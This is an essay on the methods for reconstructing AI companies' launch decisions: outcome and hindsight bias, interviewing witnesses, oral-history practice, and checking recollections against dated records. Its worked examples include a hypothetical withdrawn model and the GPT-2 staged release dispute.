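Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by stating the odds in each case. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would add five years to the man's life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when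 the man died.

Each student saw both versions, separated in the list. Across 140 such pairs, students rated the success higher in 44%, the failure higher in 9% and the two equally in the rest. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher on average.

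Twenty people is a very small sample, but the finding has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, up from 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. One likely reason is that many of the original students remembered their first answer and repeated it. Real reviewers see only one outcome, so the newer design is closer to a post-mortem. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64. So when a reviewer sincerely says they judged a launch only on what was known at the time, that is weak evidence that they did.

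Baron and Hershey found that ratings of a decision also depended on what would have happened under the rejected option. In their third experiment, 40 people rated a man's choice to take a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the choice scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way. People may similarly judge a company's decision to hold back a model as wise if a rival's model causes harm and timid if the rival's launch goes smoothly.

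Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. The students in these experiments knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew, but outsiders hardly ever know that much about an AI company. Baron and Hershey accept that someone with little other information can treat a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision, especially when the decision makers have reason to deceive. A reader who has only a company's short summary can therefore reasonably suspect carelessness after a disaster. An investigator who has the test results and messages has less reason to judge the decision by its outcome.

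### Whether executives remember their own strategy

Chief executives describing their own past decisions have more at stake than students reading about the Gurkhas. Golden (1992), in *THE PAST IS THE PAST OR IS IT*, asked chief executives about their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been at the time of the first report. In 58% of cases the later account disagreed with the earlier one, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic, and he suggested faulty memory and a wish to show past behaviour in a good light as possible causes.

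Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and thought retrospective reports were less problematic than he had suggested. They argued that researchers can use such reports if the questions consistently measure the right thing. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that they had left out important aspects of his work and compared it with studies that were not comparable. He also denied scaring researchers away from retrospective accounts, though he thought they might be taking more precautions.

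A poor question can produce inconsistent answers even when nobody has forgotten anything. Suppose executives must choose which of four descriptions fits their strategy, and they choose wrongly 20% of the time even when describing the present. If their errors are independent, the answers they give on two occasions will differ about 35% of the time without any forgetting. If the first answers have been confirmed as correct, only the second can be wrong, and the figure falls to 20%. Golden's validation of the first reports therefore strengthens his case. But some of his 58% may still come from executives who remembered correctly and found it hard to sum up a strategy in a single label.

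His two causes also need different remedies. A dated document may correct an executive who has forgotten, but an executive who is embellishing the story can adjust it to fit the document. In *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers*, Huber and Power (1985) had already complained that researchers relied on managers' recollections with little agreed method, and they proposed guidelines to make those recollections more accurate.

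### What people say when they leave

Many companies hold exit interviews, in which a member of staff, often from personnel, asks a departing employee why they are leaving. The employee may need a reference, hope to return one day or own shares that they can't sell yet, so mentioning a better salary elsewhere is often safer than criticising a manager.

In *Measurement of Reasons for Resignation of Professionals* (1975), John Hinrichs compared company exit interviews with a questionnaire and with interviews by an outside consultant. Personnel researchers usually cite the study as evidence that people who resign criticise their employer more freely to an outsider.

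Zarandona and Camuso, in *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985), compared the reasons people gave when they left a job with those they gave later. In the figures that textbooks usually quote, 38% of leavers blamed pay and benefits at the time and 4% blamed supervision. Eighteen months later, 12% blamed pay and 24% blamed supervision. Sources tend to quote these percentages without the sample size, so they deserve less confidence than they might seem to.

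Both studies suggest that a company's exit interviews are a poor guide to why its staff left. The studies are weaker evidence that the answers given later or to outsiders were true. Fischhoff and Beyth could compare people's memories with their original estimates, but nobody has an independent record of why a person resigned. Someone who has since found a better-paid job may forget how much the money mattered, and former colleagues who meet regularly may settle on one manager to blame.

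If leavers are more critical in an outside interview than in the company's own, the reason is also hard to identify. The outside interview often takes place later, with a different interviewer who usually makes a stronger promise not to reveal names, and any of these differences could explain the criticism. Interviewing the same people again after eighteen months doesn't isolate the effect of time either, because by then they may no longer need a reference.

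A researcher could separate these causes by randomly assigning each leaver to an interviewer from the company or from outside, to an interview immediately or a year later, and to notes with or without their name, which makes eight combinations. Each comparison would need roughly 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 4% against 24%. If the three causes act independently, about 90 leavers would be enough for all three comparisons, because each person counts in every one. Detecting smaller differences would take many more. A single company's safety team would rarely have that many leavers in a year, but several companies together might.

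An inquiry can use outside interviewers and strong promises without yet knowing which helps more, because both are fairly easy to provide. Outsiders may not know enough about the company's systems to notice a gap in a technical answer, so a second outside interviewer with the right expertise would help. Delaying interviews is harder to recommend because it may make people more candid while making their memories worse.

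### Anonymity and confidentiality

Interviewers often promise anonymity when they can offer only confidentiality. Unlike a researcher running an anonymous survey, an interviewer knows who is answering and can only promise not to tell. To avoid complaints like those about the WilmerHale review, an interviewer should explain at the start who will learn the witness's name, who will hear the recording and whether the company can ask for either.

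With an anonymous form, the investigator can't ask follow-up questions, confirm that the writer was at the meeting, or tell whether three similar forms came from three people or one. Anonymous forms are therefore better for finding leads than for settling what happened. A confidential interview avoids these problems, but readers of the finished account still can't judge the witness for themselves. The author can help by describing the source as specifically as is safe, for example as "a former tester who now works for a competitor".

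Anonymous interviewees may be franker, but they may also exaggerate more, since nobody will hold them to what they said. The exit-interview studies can't show which effect is larger, because they had no true account to check the answers against.

### How far this applies to AI companies

The people in these studies were students, people recruited online, chief executives and departing employees, none of them from AI companies. Staff at AI companies may be more guarded because of the contracts they have signed and the value of their shares. But much of their work leaves dated messages and test logs, so an interviewer has more to check their memories against than most employers' files would offer.

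A company could test the main finding on its own staff with two short surveys. The day before a launch, it could ask everyone involved to estimate the chance of a few specific problems, such as the model being withdrawn within a month. Six months later, it could ask them to recall their estimates, as Fischhoff and Beyth did with predictions about Nixon's trips. The difference between the original and recalled estimates would show how much hindsight bias to expect from those people on that subject, which experiments with students can't measure.

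### When to interview

It is sensible to interview people twice, because waiting may make them more candid but also harm their memory. The first interview should take place within days and before anyone circulates a draft post-mortem, because people who have read the draft may repeat its version as their own memory. For a planned release, the interviewer can talk to people before the outcome is known, which is seldom possible after a failure. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June. Even then, an early interview can reach people before they have retold the story many times.

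The second interview should wait until the witness has less to lose, perhaps because they have changed jobs, sold their shares or seen a lawsuit end. Zarandona and Camuso's interval of eighteen months is a reasonable guide, but nobody has shown that it is the best one. The interviewer should begin with the same open questions as before, and show the witness the first transcript only after they have answered.

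If the second account is more critical, the witness may have become more honest or may have more hindsight. The new material helps to tell these apart. "I always thought it would go wrong" is the kind of judgement that hindsight produces. "I asked for another week and he said no" describes an event that someone else may remember or have written down, so the interviewer can check it.

Interviewers should speak to each person separately. In a group, junior staff may hesitate to contradict a manager, and others can adopt the most confident speaker's version. Witnesses will talk to one another anyway, so it is worth asking each one whom they have discussed the events with and what they have read. Once everyone's account is on record, a joint meeting can help work out the order of events.

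### What to ask, and in what order

The experiments above did not test an interview plan, but their findings suggest one.

The interviewer should start with an open request, such as "Tell me what happened, from when you first heard the launch date", so that the witness can choose what to include. The interviewer should not interrupt, even if the account wanders.

**Interviewers should ask about events before asking for judgements.** The answer to "Who spoke next?" is easier to check than the answer to "Was the process rushed?" Someone who first says that the process was rushed may then pick out the events that fit.

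**Interviewers can fix a date and ask what the witness knew then.** They might ask the staff on call on 27 June what the alert showed on their screens, what else could have explained the alert, and what they expected to happen next. Asking about other explanations matters because a witness who knows the outcome may have stopped considering them.

Interviewers should show documents only after the witness has said what they remember. Otherwise the witness will describe the document instead of their own memory. The notes should mark whether each statement came before or after the witness saw the document. Documents shown at this point can still correct dates and bring back details the witness had forgotten.

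The interviewer should ask the person who led the launch for the best case for delay, as an objector would have made it that day, and ask an objector for the best case for launching. If the launch lead can't make the case, perhaps nobody made it to them or they didn't listen. The interviewer can then ask how else things might have turned out. This may weaken hindsight bias a little, since one possible explanation Fischhoff suggested for the bias is that people who know an outcome find it hard to imagine others.

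### One meeting, two accounts

In a hypothetical case, a company released a model in March and withdrew it in May because it gave dangerous medical advice. An interviewer asks a tester, "How did the launch team react when you warned them that the model was unsafe?" She replies, "They brushed it off. We'd all been worried about the medical answers for weeks, and they just wanted to ship."

If the interviewer had instead said, "Take me through the meeting, starting from when you came in," the tester might have answered, "I put up the results. The medical score was lower than for the last version, and I said I'd like another week to look into it. Dan asked if the drop was bigger than the usual variation, and I said I didn't know. Then somebody brought up pricing and we never went back to it."

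A post-mortem based on the first answer would report that the team ignored a safety warning. One based on the second would report that a tester asked for more time, the launch lead asked a fair question, and the meeting moved on before anyone decided. The tester needn't have lied in either version. The first question supplied the warning, the word "unsafe" and the idea that the launch team had reacted, so she only had to describe the reaction.

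A question can also lean the other way. Asked "I take it everyone was comfortable by then?", she might have replied, "Pretty much, yes. There was one score I wanted to look at, but it wasn't a blocker." An interviewer from the company could ask that without meaning any harm, and the account would then omit her request for another week.

Even after asking the neutral question, the interviewer still needs to know whether she said aloud that she wanted a week or only thought it, and whether Dan would agree that the meeting never returned to the subject. Both questions are about what happened in the room, so the other people who were there can help answer them.

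### What the witness saw, and who is speaking

For every important statement, the interviewer should ask how the witness knows it. People repeat what colleagues told them in the same tone as what they saw themselves, and after a year they may no longer notice the difference.

| What the tester said | How she knows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for another week." | She said it herself | Ask the others who were there |
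| "Dan had already promised the date to the board." | A colleague told her that afternoon | Interview the colleague, then Dan |
| "The lawyers were unhappy too." | She guessed from a lawyer's silence | Ask the lawyer, and don't count it as an objection yet |
| "Everyone knew it would go wrong." | She can't name anyone who said so | Ask what she herself expected that day |

The interview should end with questions about the witness's interests: their present employer, any shares or legal claims, and whether they hope to return to the company or are writing about it themselves. These questions can sound like an accusation if they come first. Asking everyone in the same words gives critics less reason to feel singled out. The interviewer should date the answers, because a witness may join a rival between interviews.

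Interviewers should write down the same facts about themselves, along with their first guess, made before they spoke to anyone, about what happened. If their finished account closely matches that guess, a colleague should check the transcripts for leading questions.

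## Oral histories and books: access, cooperation and delayed release

A historian of an AI company has to decide early whether to ask the company for help. A company that agrees can provide access to executives and documents, and let current staff know they have permission to talk. It can also suggest whom to interview, and withdraw its help if it dislikes the questions. A historian who works without the company's help can approach anyone, but will depend more on former staff and leaked documents.

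### What access costs

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 for MIT Technology Review. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that OpenAI had tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to. She concluded in her profile that the company's public image did not match its conduct. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years, according to Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review of her book *Empire of AI*.

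When Hao began the book, OpenAI said it would cooperate, but it changed its mind after almost six months of negotiations. She described the talks in a Mashable interview, reposted by Creative Collaboration as *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). While negotiating with the communications team, she hesitated to contact employees directly. She began to wonder whether the company was offering interviews as a "carrot" to influence how many people she approached. As time ran short, she emailed staff anyway, and she suspects this frustrated the company.

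Hao is guessing at OpenAI's motives, and a busy press office can let talks drag on without meaning to. But an author who waits for permission loses months of interviews whatever the reason for the delay. Historians can protect themselves by telling the company at the start that they will write to everyone on their list of participants while the talks continue.

Hao's account of her access also varies. In 2025 she credited OpenAI with being open to cooperating at first. A year later she told Cadwalladr that, after the profile, the company had blacklisted her from ever interviewing its people again. The edited conversation does not mention the six months of talks. The two versions are compatible, because the talks never led to the interviews she wanted, but someone who read only the later version would not know that OpenAI had considered helping.

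Hao thought that losing access made her reporting more aggressive and her book stronger, though it also made it harder to reflect OpenAI's perspective accurately. Shortly before the book's publication, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the coming books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, and that "some people are so intent on twisting things". He did not name Hao or identify an error. A company can dismiss a whole book this way more easily if it never answered the author's questions, because it does not have to explain which answers the author misused.

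### Four accounts and their witnesses

Hao says she conducted "over 300 interviews with around 260 people", as quoted in C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. About 90 were current or former OpenAI staff, and 40 were current or former staff of Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025). The rest included people whom corporate histories usually leave out, such as a Kenyan contractor who had read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for it. Altman declined to speak to her.

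These figures are more informative than most, but they combine current and former staff. Readers can't tell how many of the 90 had left OpenAI, which is the number they most need to judge survivorship bias. The totals also average little more than one interview per person, so Hao probably spoke to most people only once and had few chances to compare a witness's earlier and later accounts.

Hao writes in her author's note that she corroborated each scene with at least two people or with documents and notes from the time. This demanding rule did not prevent a serious numerical error. She told Hendrix that a planned Google data centre in Chile would have used over a thousand times as much water as local residents. In November 2025, after outsiders had checked the book, she acknowledged that it overestimated a Chilean data centre's water use by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit conversion error.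 Outsiders could find this mistake because they could check the arithmetic, but they have no similar way to check a scene that two unnamed people remember.

Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote *The Optimist* with Altman's participation. The publisher's description, in Regina Public Library's *The optimist*, cites more than 250 interviews, including with Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors. The book's British page, W. W. Norton's *The Optimist*, cites "more than two hundred". Both figures can be true, but they count interviews, so the number of people interviewed is unknown. Family and teachers can also explain Altman's character better than they can explain a launch they did not attend.

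Altman's help doesn't seem to have made Hagey's book flattering. A review quoted by its publisher, W. W. Norton, calls it critical, though publishers choose which reviews to quote. Hagey and Hao reportedly drew on many of the same sources, so when their books agree on a detail, the same witness may have told both of them.

Sebastian Mallaby had the closest access. He negotiated it with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to *Book Review*, a Substack post on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* reports more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, as well as interviews with rivals, academic mentors, business partners and an estranged co-founder. The council employs Mallaby, so its description is partly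 publicity.

His publisher, Penguin, says he had three years of access and hundreds of hours of interviews with Hassabis, his inner circle, detractors and rivals. If "hundreds" means at least two hundred, interviews with Hassabis himself probably took up less than a fifth of the time. The interviewees include an estranged co-founder, which shows that a historian with the company's cooperation can still reach people who have fallen out with its leader. But the interviewees the council lists are mostly senior, and a junior tester is more likely to know what happened to a particular warning.

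The timing of Mallaby's access may matter more than the amount. Because he began before ChatGPT came out, he could ask Hassabis about decisions at DeepMind before their results were known, then ask again two years later. If he kept dated recordings, a historian could later measure how Hassabis's account changed, much as Golden did with chief executives.

Anthropic's recorded conversation among its co-founders, *Building Anthropic*, opens with them questioning one another. When one says he thought Dario Amodei had pitched Jared Kaplan on working in AI, Amodei replies that he never explicitly did, but just kept showing Kaplan results until Kaplan agreed. A group can correct a member's memory in this way, at least when nobody has anything to lose. An outside interviewer would be more likely than a co-founder to ask who had argued against one of the company's decisions, or why someone had left.

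Most of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so the recording is testimony from former staff when they discuss OpenAI and an official company account when they discuss Anthropic. Historians can use both parts, but they should allow for rivalry in what the founders say about OpenAI and seek accounts of Anthropic from people who weren't on camera.

| Work | Interviews | Who spoke | Company's cooperation |
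|---|---|---|---|
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | Over 300, with about 260 people | About 90 current and former OpenAI staff, 40 from other AI companies, and outsiders including contractors and activists | OpenAI offered it, then withdrew |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | More than 250 | Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors, among others | Altman and OpenAI took part |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | Hundreds of hours, over thirty of them with Hassabis | Hassabis, his inner circle, mentors, partners, rivals and an estranged co-founder | Negotiated access to Hassabis and DeepMind |
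| *Building Anthropic* | One recorded conversation | Co-founders, by name | Anthropic produced it |

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

The split that produced Anthropic shows how much an explanation can depend on its source. In remarks that Nolan cited from Hao's book, Dario and Daniela Amodei called Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", which makes the split sound like a conflict over his conduct.

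Matuschak records two earlier explanations of the split in *Anthropic AI*, a page of personal notes. In a press report, two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In a video from March 2022, Daniela Amodei said the founders had wanted to get their group together for a "focused kind of research bet" on steerable, interpretable and reliable systems. She does not mention a dispute in the passage Matuschak quotes.

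All three explanations could be true. Microsoft's money may have changed the company's direction, the change may have led to a conflict with Altman, and those who lost it may have wanted to pursue their own research. But someone who relied only on Daniela Amodei's 2022 account would not know to look for a disagreement.

Some of this difference is probably due to who was speaking. In 2022 Daniela Amodei was speaking under her own name as president of a young company that needed investors and recruits. A public quarrel with her former employer could have harmed her. The two unnamed people could mention a disagreement more safely.

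However, the date of an account may matter as much as the speaker. If the Amodeis complained about Altman's tactics while they still worked at OpenAI, they had no rival company to promote. By the time Hao published in 2025, Anthropic was one of OpenAI's main rivals, and founders looking back at that point had a commercial reason to remember their old employer harshly. A historian could begin to separate the effects of date and speaker by comparing what the same founder said in 2021, 2022 and 2025. Interviewing people who supported OpenAI's direction and stayed would also help, since they gain nothing from Anthropic's version.

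The founders' memories of GPT-2 show a similar influence. In a machine transcript on Coconote of what appears to be the same founders' conversation, one speaker recalls being in an English airport, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles, and messaging Dario Amodei that it actually worked. Another remark describes the release as a "slightly strange safety oriented thing" they did together, and Anthropic as a much larger one. That makes the release sound like preparation for a company that nobody had yet planned. Miles Brundage, who also worked on the release but did not help found Anthropic, cites it as evidence that OpenAI already knew how to release models gradually. Brundage and the founders agree that OpenAI was being careful, but they fit the release into different later stories.

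For some decisions, only one person has given a public account. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude, its chatbot, in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he thought the world had "probably" gained a few months. He also said that the delay had a clear business cost. That claim makes his story more believable, but it also makes the company look more principled.

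People who worked on that early Claude could say whether the model was ready, whether anyone gave other reasons for waiting, and who wanted to release it. A colleague who argued for release would be the dissenter in this case, and investigators who look only for people urging caution would miss that person.

### What oral historians do differently

Oral historians record interviews for others to consult, so they have to agree on more terms with the witness in advance than a reporter does. They call the witness the narrator. The Oral History Association, the US professional body, publishes principles and best practices that cover this agreement.

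The interviewer first obtains **informed consent** by explaining, before recording, the purpose of the project, who will keep the recording, how people may use it, and what the narrator can restrict or refuse. After the recording, the narrator signs a release, which the archive usually needs because narrators generally own the copyright in their own words. This kind of explanation would have helped the WilmerHale witnesses who doubted that the investigators would keep them anonymous. Some people will refuse to take part once they hear an honest account of the risks. For those who agree, signing a consent form doesn't release them from a confidentiality agreement with an employer.

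**Review** lets narrators read and correct the transcript before the archive opens it. Machine transcripts particularly need this check. In Coconote's transcript, the founders' reminiscence about the GPT-2 release breaks off into the meaningless phrase "then she got too long".

Even an accurate transcript can mislead if it leaves out a speaker's hedges. A person who transcribed an Anthropic leadership conversation for the LessWrong forum cut most of the speakers' "like"s but kept those that seemed to express uncertainty. Another transcriber, commenting on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, described doing the same because removing hedges from contentious statements could mislead readers. If a narrator says "I think we, like, sort of knew," and the transcript reads "We knew," a historian may mistake a vague suspicion for an admission.

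But narrators who can correct a transcript can also make their role look better. Suppose a former product lead says on the recording, "I saw that the score had dropped and I didn't tell the board." A month later she changes this to "The board did not receive the final score." The new sentence is true, but it no longer reveals who withheld the score. Archivists can't tell whether she had second thoughts about her accuracy or had spoken to a lawyer.

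An archive can limit the damage from a narrator's edits by keeping the recording and the original and edited transcripts, and by marking substantive changes in the public version. It can also offer to close a sensitive passage for some years so that the narrator doesn't need to rewrite it. Narrators may be more guarded if they know the original will be kept, but without it nobody could see what had changed. The company should not also have a right of review. If a narrator still works there, the interviewer should ask whether anyone else will read the draft.

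**Deposit** means placing the recording in an archive that preserves it and lets others use it. Reporters rarely deposit their interviews. A later historian could use Hao's notes, or those from The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, which took 18 months according to ForkLog, to check how well the published text reflects what people said. But those people agreed to help with a book or an article, some perhaps on condition of anonymity, so the reporters would have to ask them again before depositing the material. Asking is much easier at the time of the interview, when the reporter still has everyone's contact details.

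Archives also need money, and AI companies are obvious donors. A gift need not do much harm if the archive chooses the narrators, controls access and publishes the gift's terms. But a donor that supplies the list of narrators has the same influence as a company that picks the witnesses for its own review.

**An embargo** keeps an interview closed until an agreed date or event. It can help interviewers get an account that is both fresh and candid, because a tester can describe a launch the same month, knowing the recording will stay closed until she has sold her shares or changed careers. A fixed date works better than an event such as a stock market listing, which may never happen.

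The public learns nothing from an embargoed interview until its release, so embargoes suit historians better than investigators who want to prevent the next failure. The people the narrator criticises may also have died or forgotten the events before they can reply. And a narrator who tells an interviewer about a confidential test result has still disclosed it to an outsider, even if the embargo keeps the recording from everyone else for twenty years.

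### When a court wants the tapes

The best-known failure of an embargo involved the Belfast Project at Boston College. Between 2001 and 2006, interviewers recorded former members of paramilitary groups from both sides of the conflict in Northern Ireland. The narrators believed their interviews would stay sealed until they died. The college's contract with the project's director promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed, but the forms the narrators signed left out that limit.

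In 2011 the US government, at the United Kingdom's request, subpoenaed interviews held by Boston College that might help police investigate the 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville. The college and the researchers fought the subpoenas in court, and an appeals court reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11. The college later offered to return recordings to the people interviewed, so future historians may have lost some of the collection.

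The recordings were also poor evidence. In 2019 a Belfast judge refused to let prosecutors use them against a man accused of involvement in the murder. He criticised the interviewer as biased, and thought the promise of secrecy had left narrators free to lie, exaggerate and blame others as well as to tell the truth. Long embargoes may have the same effect in any field, because narrators who expect to be dead or retired by publication don't have to face anyone who can contradict them.

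A murder inquiry is an extreme case, but AI companies are often in court, and an opposing lawyer might well want a recorded interview about a safety failure. An archive should therefore promise confidentiality only as far as the law allows and state that limit on the form the narrator signs. The interviewer should also begin checking the account before the embargo ends. They can ask during the interview who else was present and which documents would support the account, and deposit those notes with the recording.

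### Who could record the history of AI companies

Two American institutions already have the necessary experience. The Charles Babbage Institute at the University of Minnesota holds interviews with Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and other founders of AI research, and many of the interviews are about government funding of computing. The Computer History Museum in California has over a thousand oral histories from across the computer industry.

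In 2025 the museum also released the source code of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom. Google owned the code, and negotiating its release took the museum about five years. Since a harmless old program took that long, historians should not expect a company to hand over messages about a disputed launch any sooner.

Both collections cover computing as a whole, and their best-known interviews on AI are with eminent researchers. A project on a particular release would have to recruit differently. Interviewers could start with the list of participants and speak to testers, contractors and departed staff before the executives, who will have many other chances to give their accounts. Junior staff are harder to trace after a few years because they change jobs and seldom appear in the press. If archivists wait until a company is considered historic, they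 will probably find its founders but few of the people who tested its models.

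## Checking recollections against records made at the time

In the hypothetical case of the model withdrawn for dangerous medical advice, the tester remembers asking for another week. Suppose Dan, the launch lead, remembers no such request. More interviews may only add people to each side. A contemporaneous record, such as a message, memo, test log or set of minutes made at the time, may settle the point, or at least show which of the two gave the same account before anyone knew how the launch would turn out.

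### Building the timeline

Investigators should put the records in date order before reading the interview transcripts. Otherwise they will tend to find the documents that fit whichever account impressed them most. Each entry needs two dates, one for the event and one for the record, because someone may write up the minutes a week late, after a problem has appeared. Each entry should also list the record's author, its intended reader, and the author's sources.

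The investigators put recollections in a separate column, in the witness's own words. They then mark each claim "documented" if they have read a record from the time that supports it, "witnessed" if someone who was present vouches for it, or "second-hand" if their source heard it from somebody else. They add "disputed" if another witness or a record contradicts the claim. The entries below continue the invented case.

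| When | Record | What witnesses say now | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 10:12 | Test log with a medical score of 71, down from 78 | Tester: "The medical score was lower than for the last version." | Documented |
| 4 March, 14:00 | Calendar entry for the launch meeting; no minutes | Tester: "I said I'd like another week." Dan: "Nobody asked for more time." | Witnessed, disputed |
| 4 March, 16:40 | Tester's message to a friend: "asked for a week, they talked about pricing" | Tester had forgotten sending it | Documented, as her account that day |
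| 5 March | None found | Tester: "Dan had already promised the date to the board." | Second-hand |

She wrote the 16:40 message two months before the company withdrew the model, so hindsight can't have shaped it. The message still doesn't prove that she asked for a week, since she may have exaggerated to her friend.

A record is good evidence only of what its author could have known. An email that reads "Dan has agreed to the delay" shows that the sender believed Dan had agreed, or wanted someone else to believe it. Missing minutes mean little if the launch team never kept any, but they are more significant if the team kept minutes of every other meeting that month.

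### How records mislead

People adapt what they write to its readers, especially in official statements. While Altman was out of his job in November 2023, he and Microsoft's Satya Nadella worked on a public statement by text message. Altman suggested saying their top priority was to "save openai", but Nadella preferred "to ensure OpenAI continues to thrive". A historian with only Nadella's wording would miss how alarmed Altman was.

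The directors who had dismissed Altman were just as careful. On legal advice, they announced only that he had not been consistently candid. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, Nadella testified in 2026 that this wording "just didn't sort of suffice" because he wanted to know about the incidents behind it.

People also write private messages with a reader in mind. Jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw a text exchange from those days in which Altman asked Mira Murati, then the interim chief executive, whether things were going well or badly. She replied, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reports. Murati had supplied material for the case against Altman, though her reply, read alone, could pass for an ally's. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* describes evidence that she discussed his possible return with him while privately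 supporting the board's original decision. She testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. She may have changed her mind within a few days, or told each side the part it wanted to hear. To tell which, an investigator would need her messages to both sides in the order she sent them.

People also keep awkward subjects off the record by calling or talking in person, so the files will contain more of what staff felt safe writing down than of what worried them.

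Records also disappear, sometimes because the sender intended it. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever sent fellow directors his memos about Altman as disappearing messages, so that nobody else would see them. Reporters have since read the memos, so somebody evidently kept copies. Messages that nobody had a reason to copy are less likely to survive.

Anyone relying on a company's web page should save a dated copy, because organisations edit their pages, often without noting the changes. In May 2019 Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman had run, posted that he was becoming its chairman. Within a few months it had changed the post to state that he had stepped away from any formal position, and it later removed that statement. A securities filing from 2021 still listed him as chairman, though Altman says he did not know this until much later.

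Selective saving is hard to detect because every saved document may be real. A person who expects a dispute keeps the messages that support their side and has no reason to keep the rest. The best remedy is to request the whole thread, along with messages from several days before and after it, and to ask the people criticised in the account what is missing.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 statements about GPT-2 are public, so outsiders can test Miles Brundage's charge that the company later rewrote its history. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only a small version, citing concern about people using such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Decoder). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

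By May the company was calling this a staged release, which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". It wanted to give people time to assess the models at each stage.

Six years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* put the episode in a different context. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It said this expectation leads to treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, so it prefers to release systems and learn from how people use them, which it calls iterative deployment.

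Brundage replied that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He asked how much of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump and answered, "None of it." Records from 2019 support some claims in the two accounts much better than others.

| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence from 2019 | Mark |
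|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI held back the full model for fear of misuse | Both | Its announcement gives this reason | Documented |
| OpenAI released the model in steps | Brundage; OpenAI's 2025 text has only "initially didn't release" | Four release dates and the definition of staged release | Documented |
| The caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly | OpenAI, in 2025 | The stated reasons concern misuse of this model | Disputed |
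| The caution was out of proportion | OpenAI, in 2025 | Some researchers said so at the time; OpenAI's staff disagreed | Disputed |
| Security experts thanked OpenAI for its caution | Brundage | None published by either side | Witnessed |

The record supports Brundage on the third claim, which matters most. Someone can worry that a text generator will write abuse or phishing emails without having any theory about how AGI will arrive. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in 2024, when it advised a US government agency on whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. OpenAI recalled that GPT-2 had seemed very useful but that it hadn't been sure whether the model could help with malicious tasks, so it "opted to experiment" with a staged release.

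The company wrote the two accounts for different readers. In 2024 it cited GPT-2 as an early example of careful judgement when explaining to officials its caution about open weights. In 2025 it was defending frequent releases, and used GPT-2 to illustrate the attitude it had outgrown.

OpenAI's later account has some support, though. In its February 2019 announcement, the company called the decision an experiment and predicted that AI researchers would eventually need norms for what to publish. So it was partly practising for more capable models, as it claimed in 2025. But this doesn't show that anyone expected a jump, because people who expect gradual progress can practise too.

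Public statements are also weak evidence of motive. An executive who privately feared a sudden leap in capability might still have talked to the press about fake news because it sounded less strange. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* notes that Brundage was closely involved in the discussions and helped devise the release strategy. He can testify to what people argued in those discussions, but his phrase "none of it" also covers the private reasoning of everyone who had a say, which one participant cannot fully know. Emails from January and February 2019 would be better evidence than either side's statements. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment, and Brundage declined to add to his posts.

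The dispute matters to Brundage because he thought the new version of the history set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are treated as alarmists until they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If OpenAI's staff are told that the company's first famous act of caution was a mistake based on an outdated theory, the next tester who asks for a delay may be less likely to get one.

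No document can settle whether the caution was out of proportion. But Nolan reports that many academic researchers called the risk overblown in 2019, and that some suspected a publicity stunt, so OpenAI didn't invent the criticism with hindsight.

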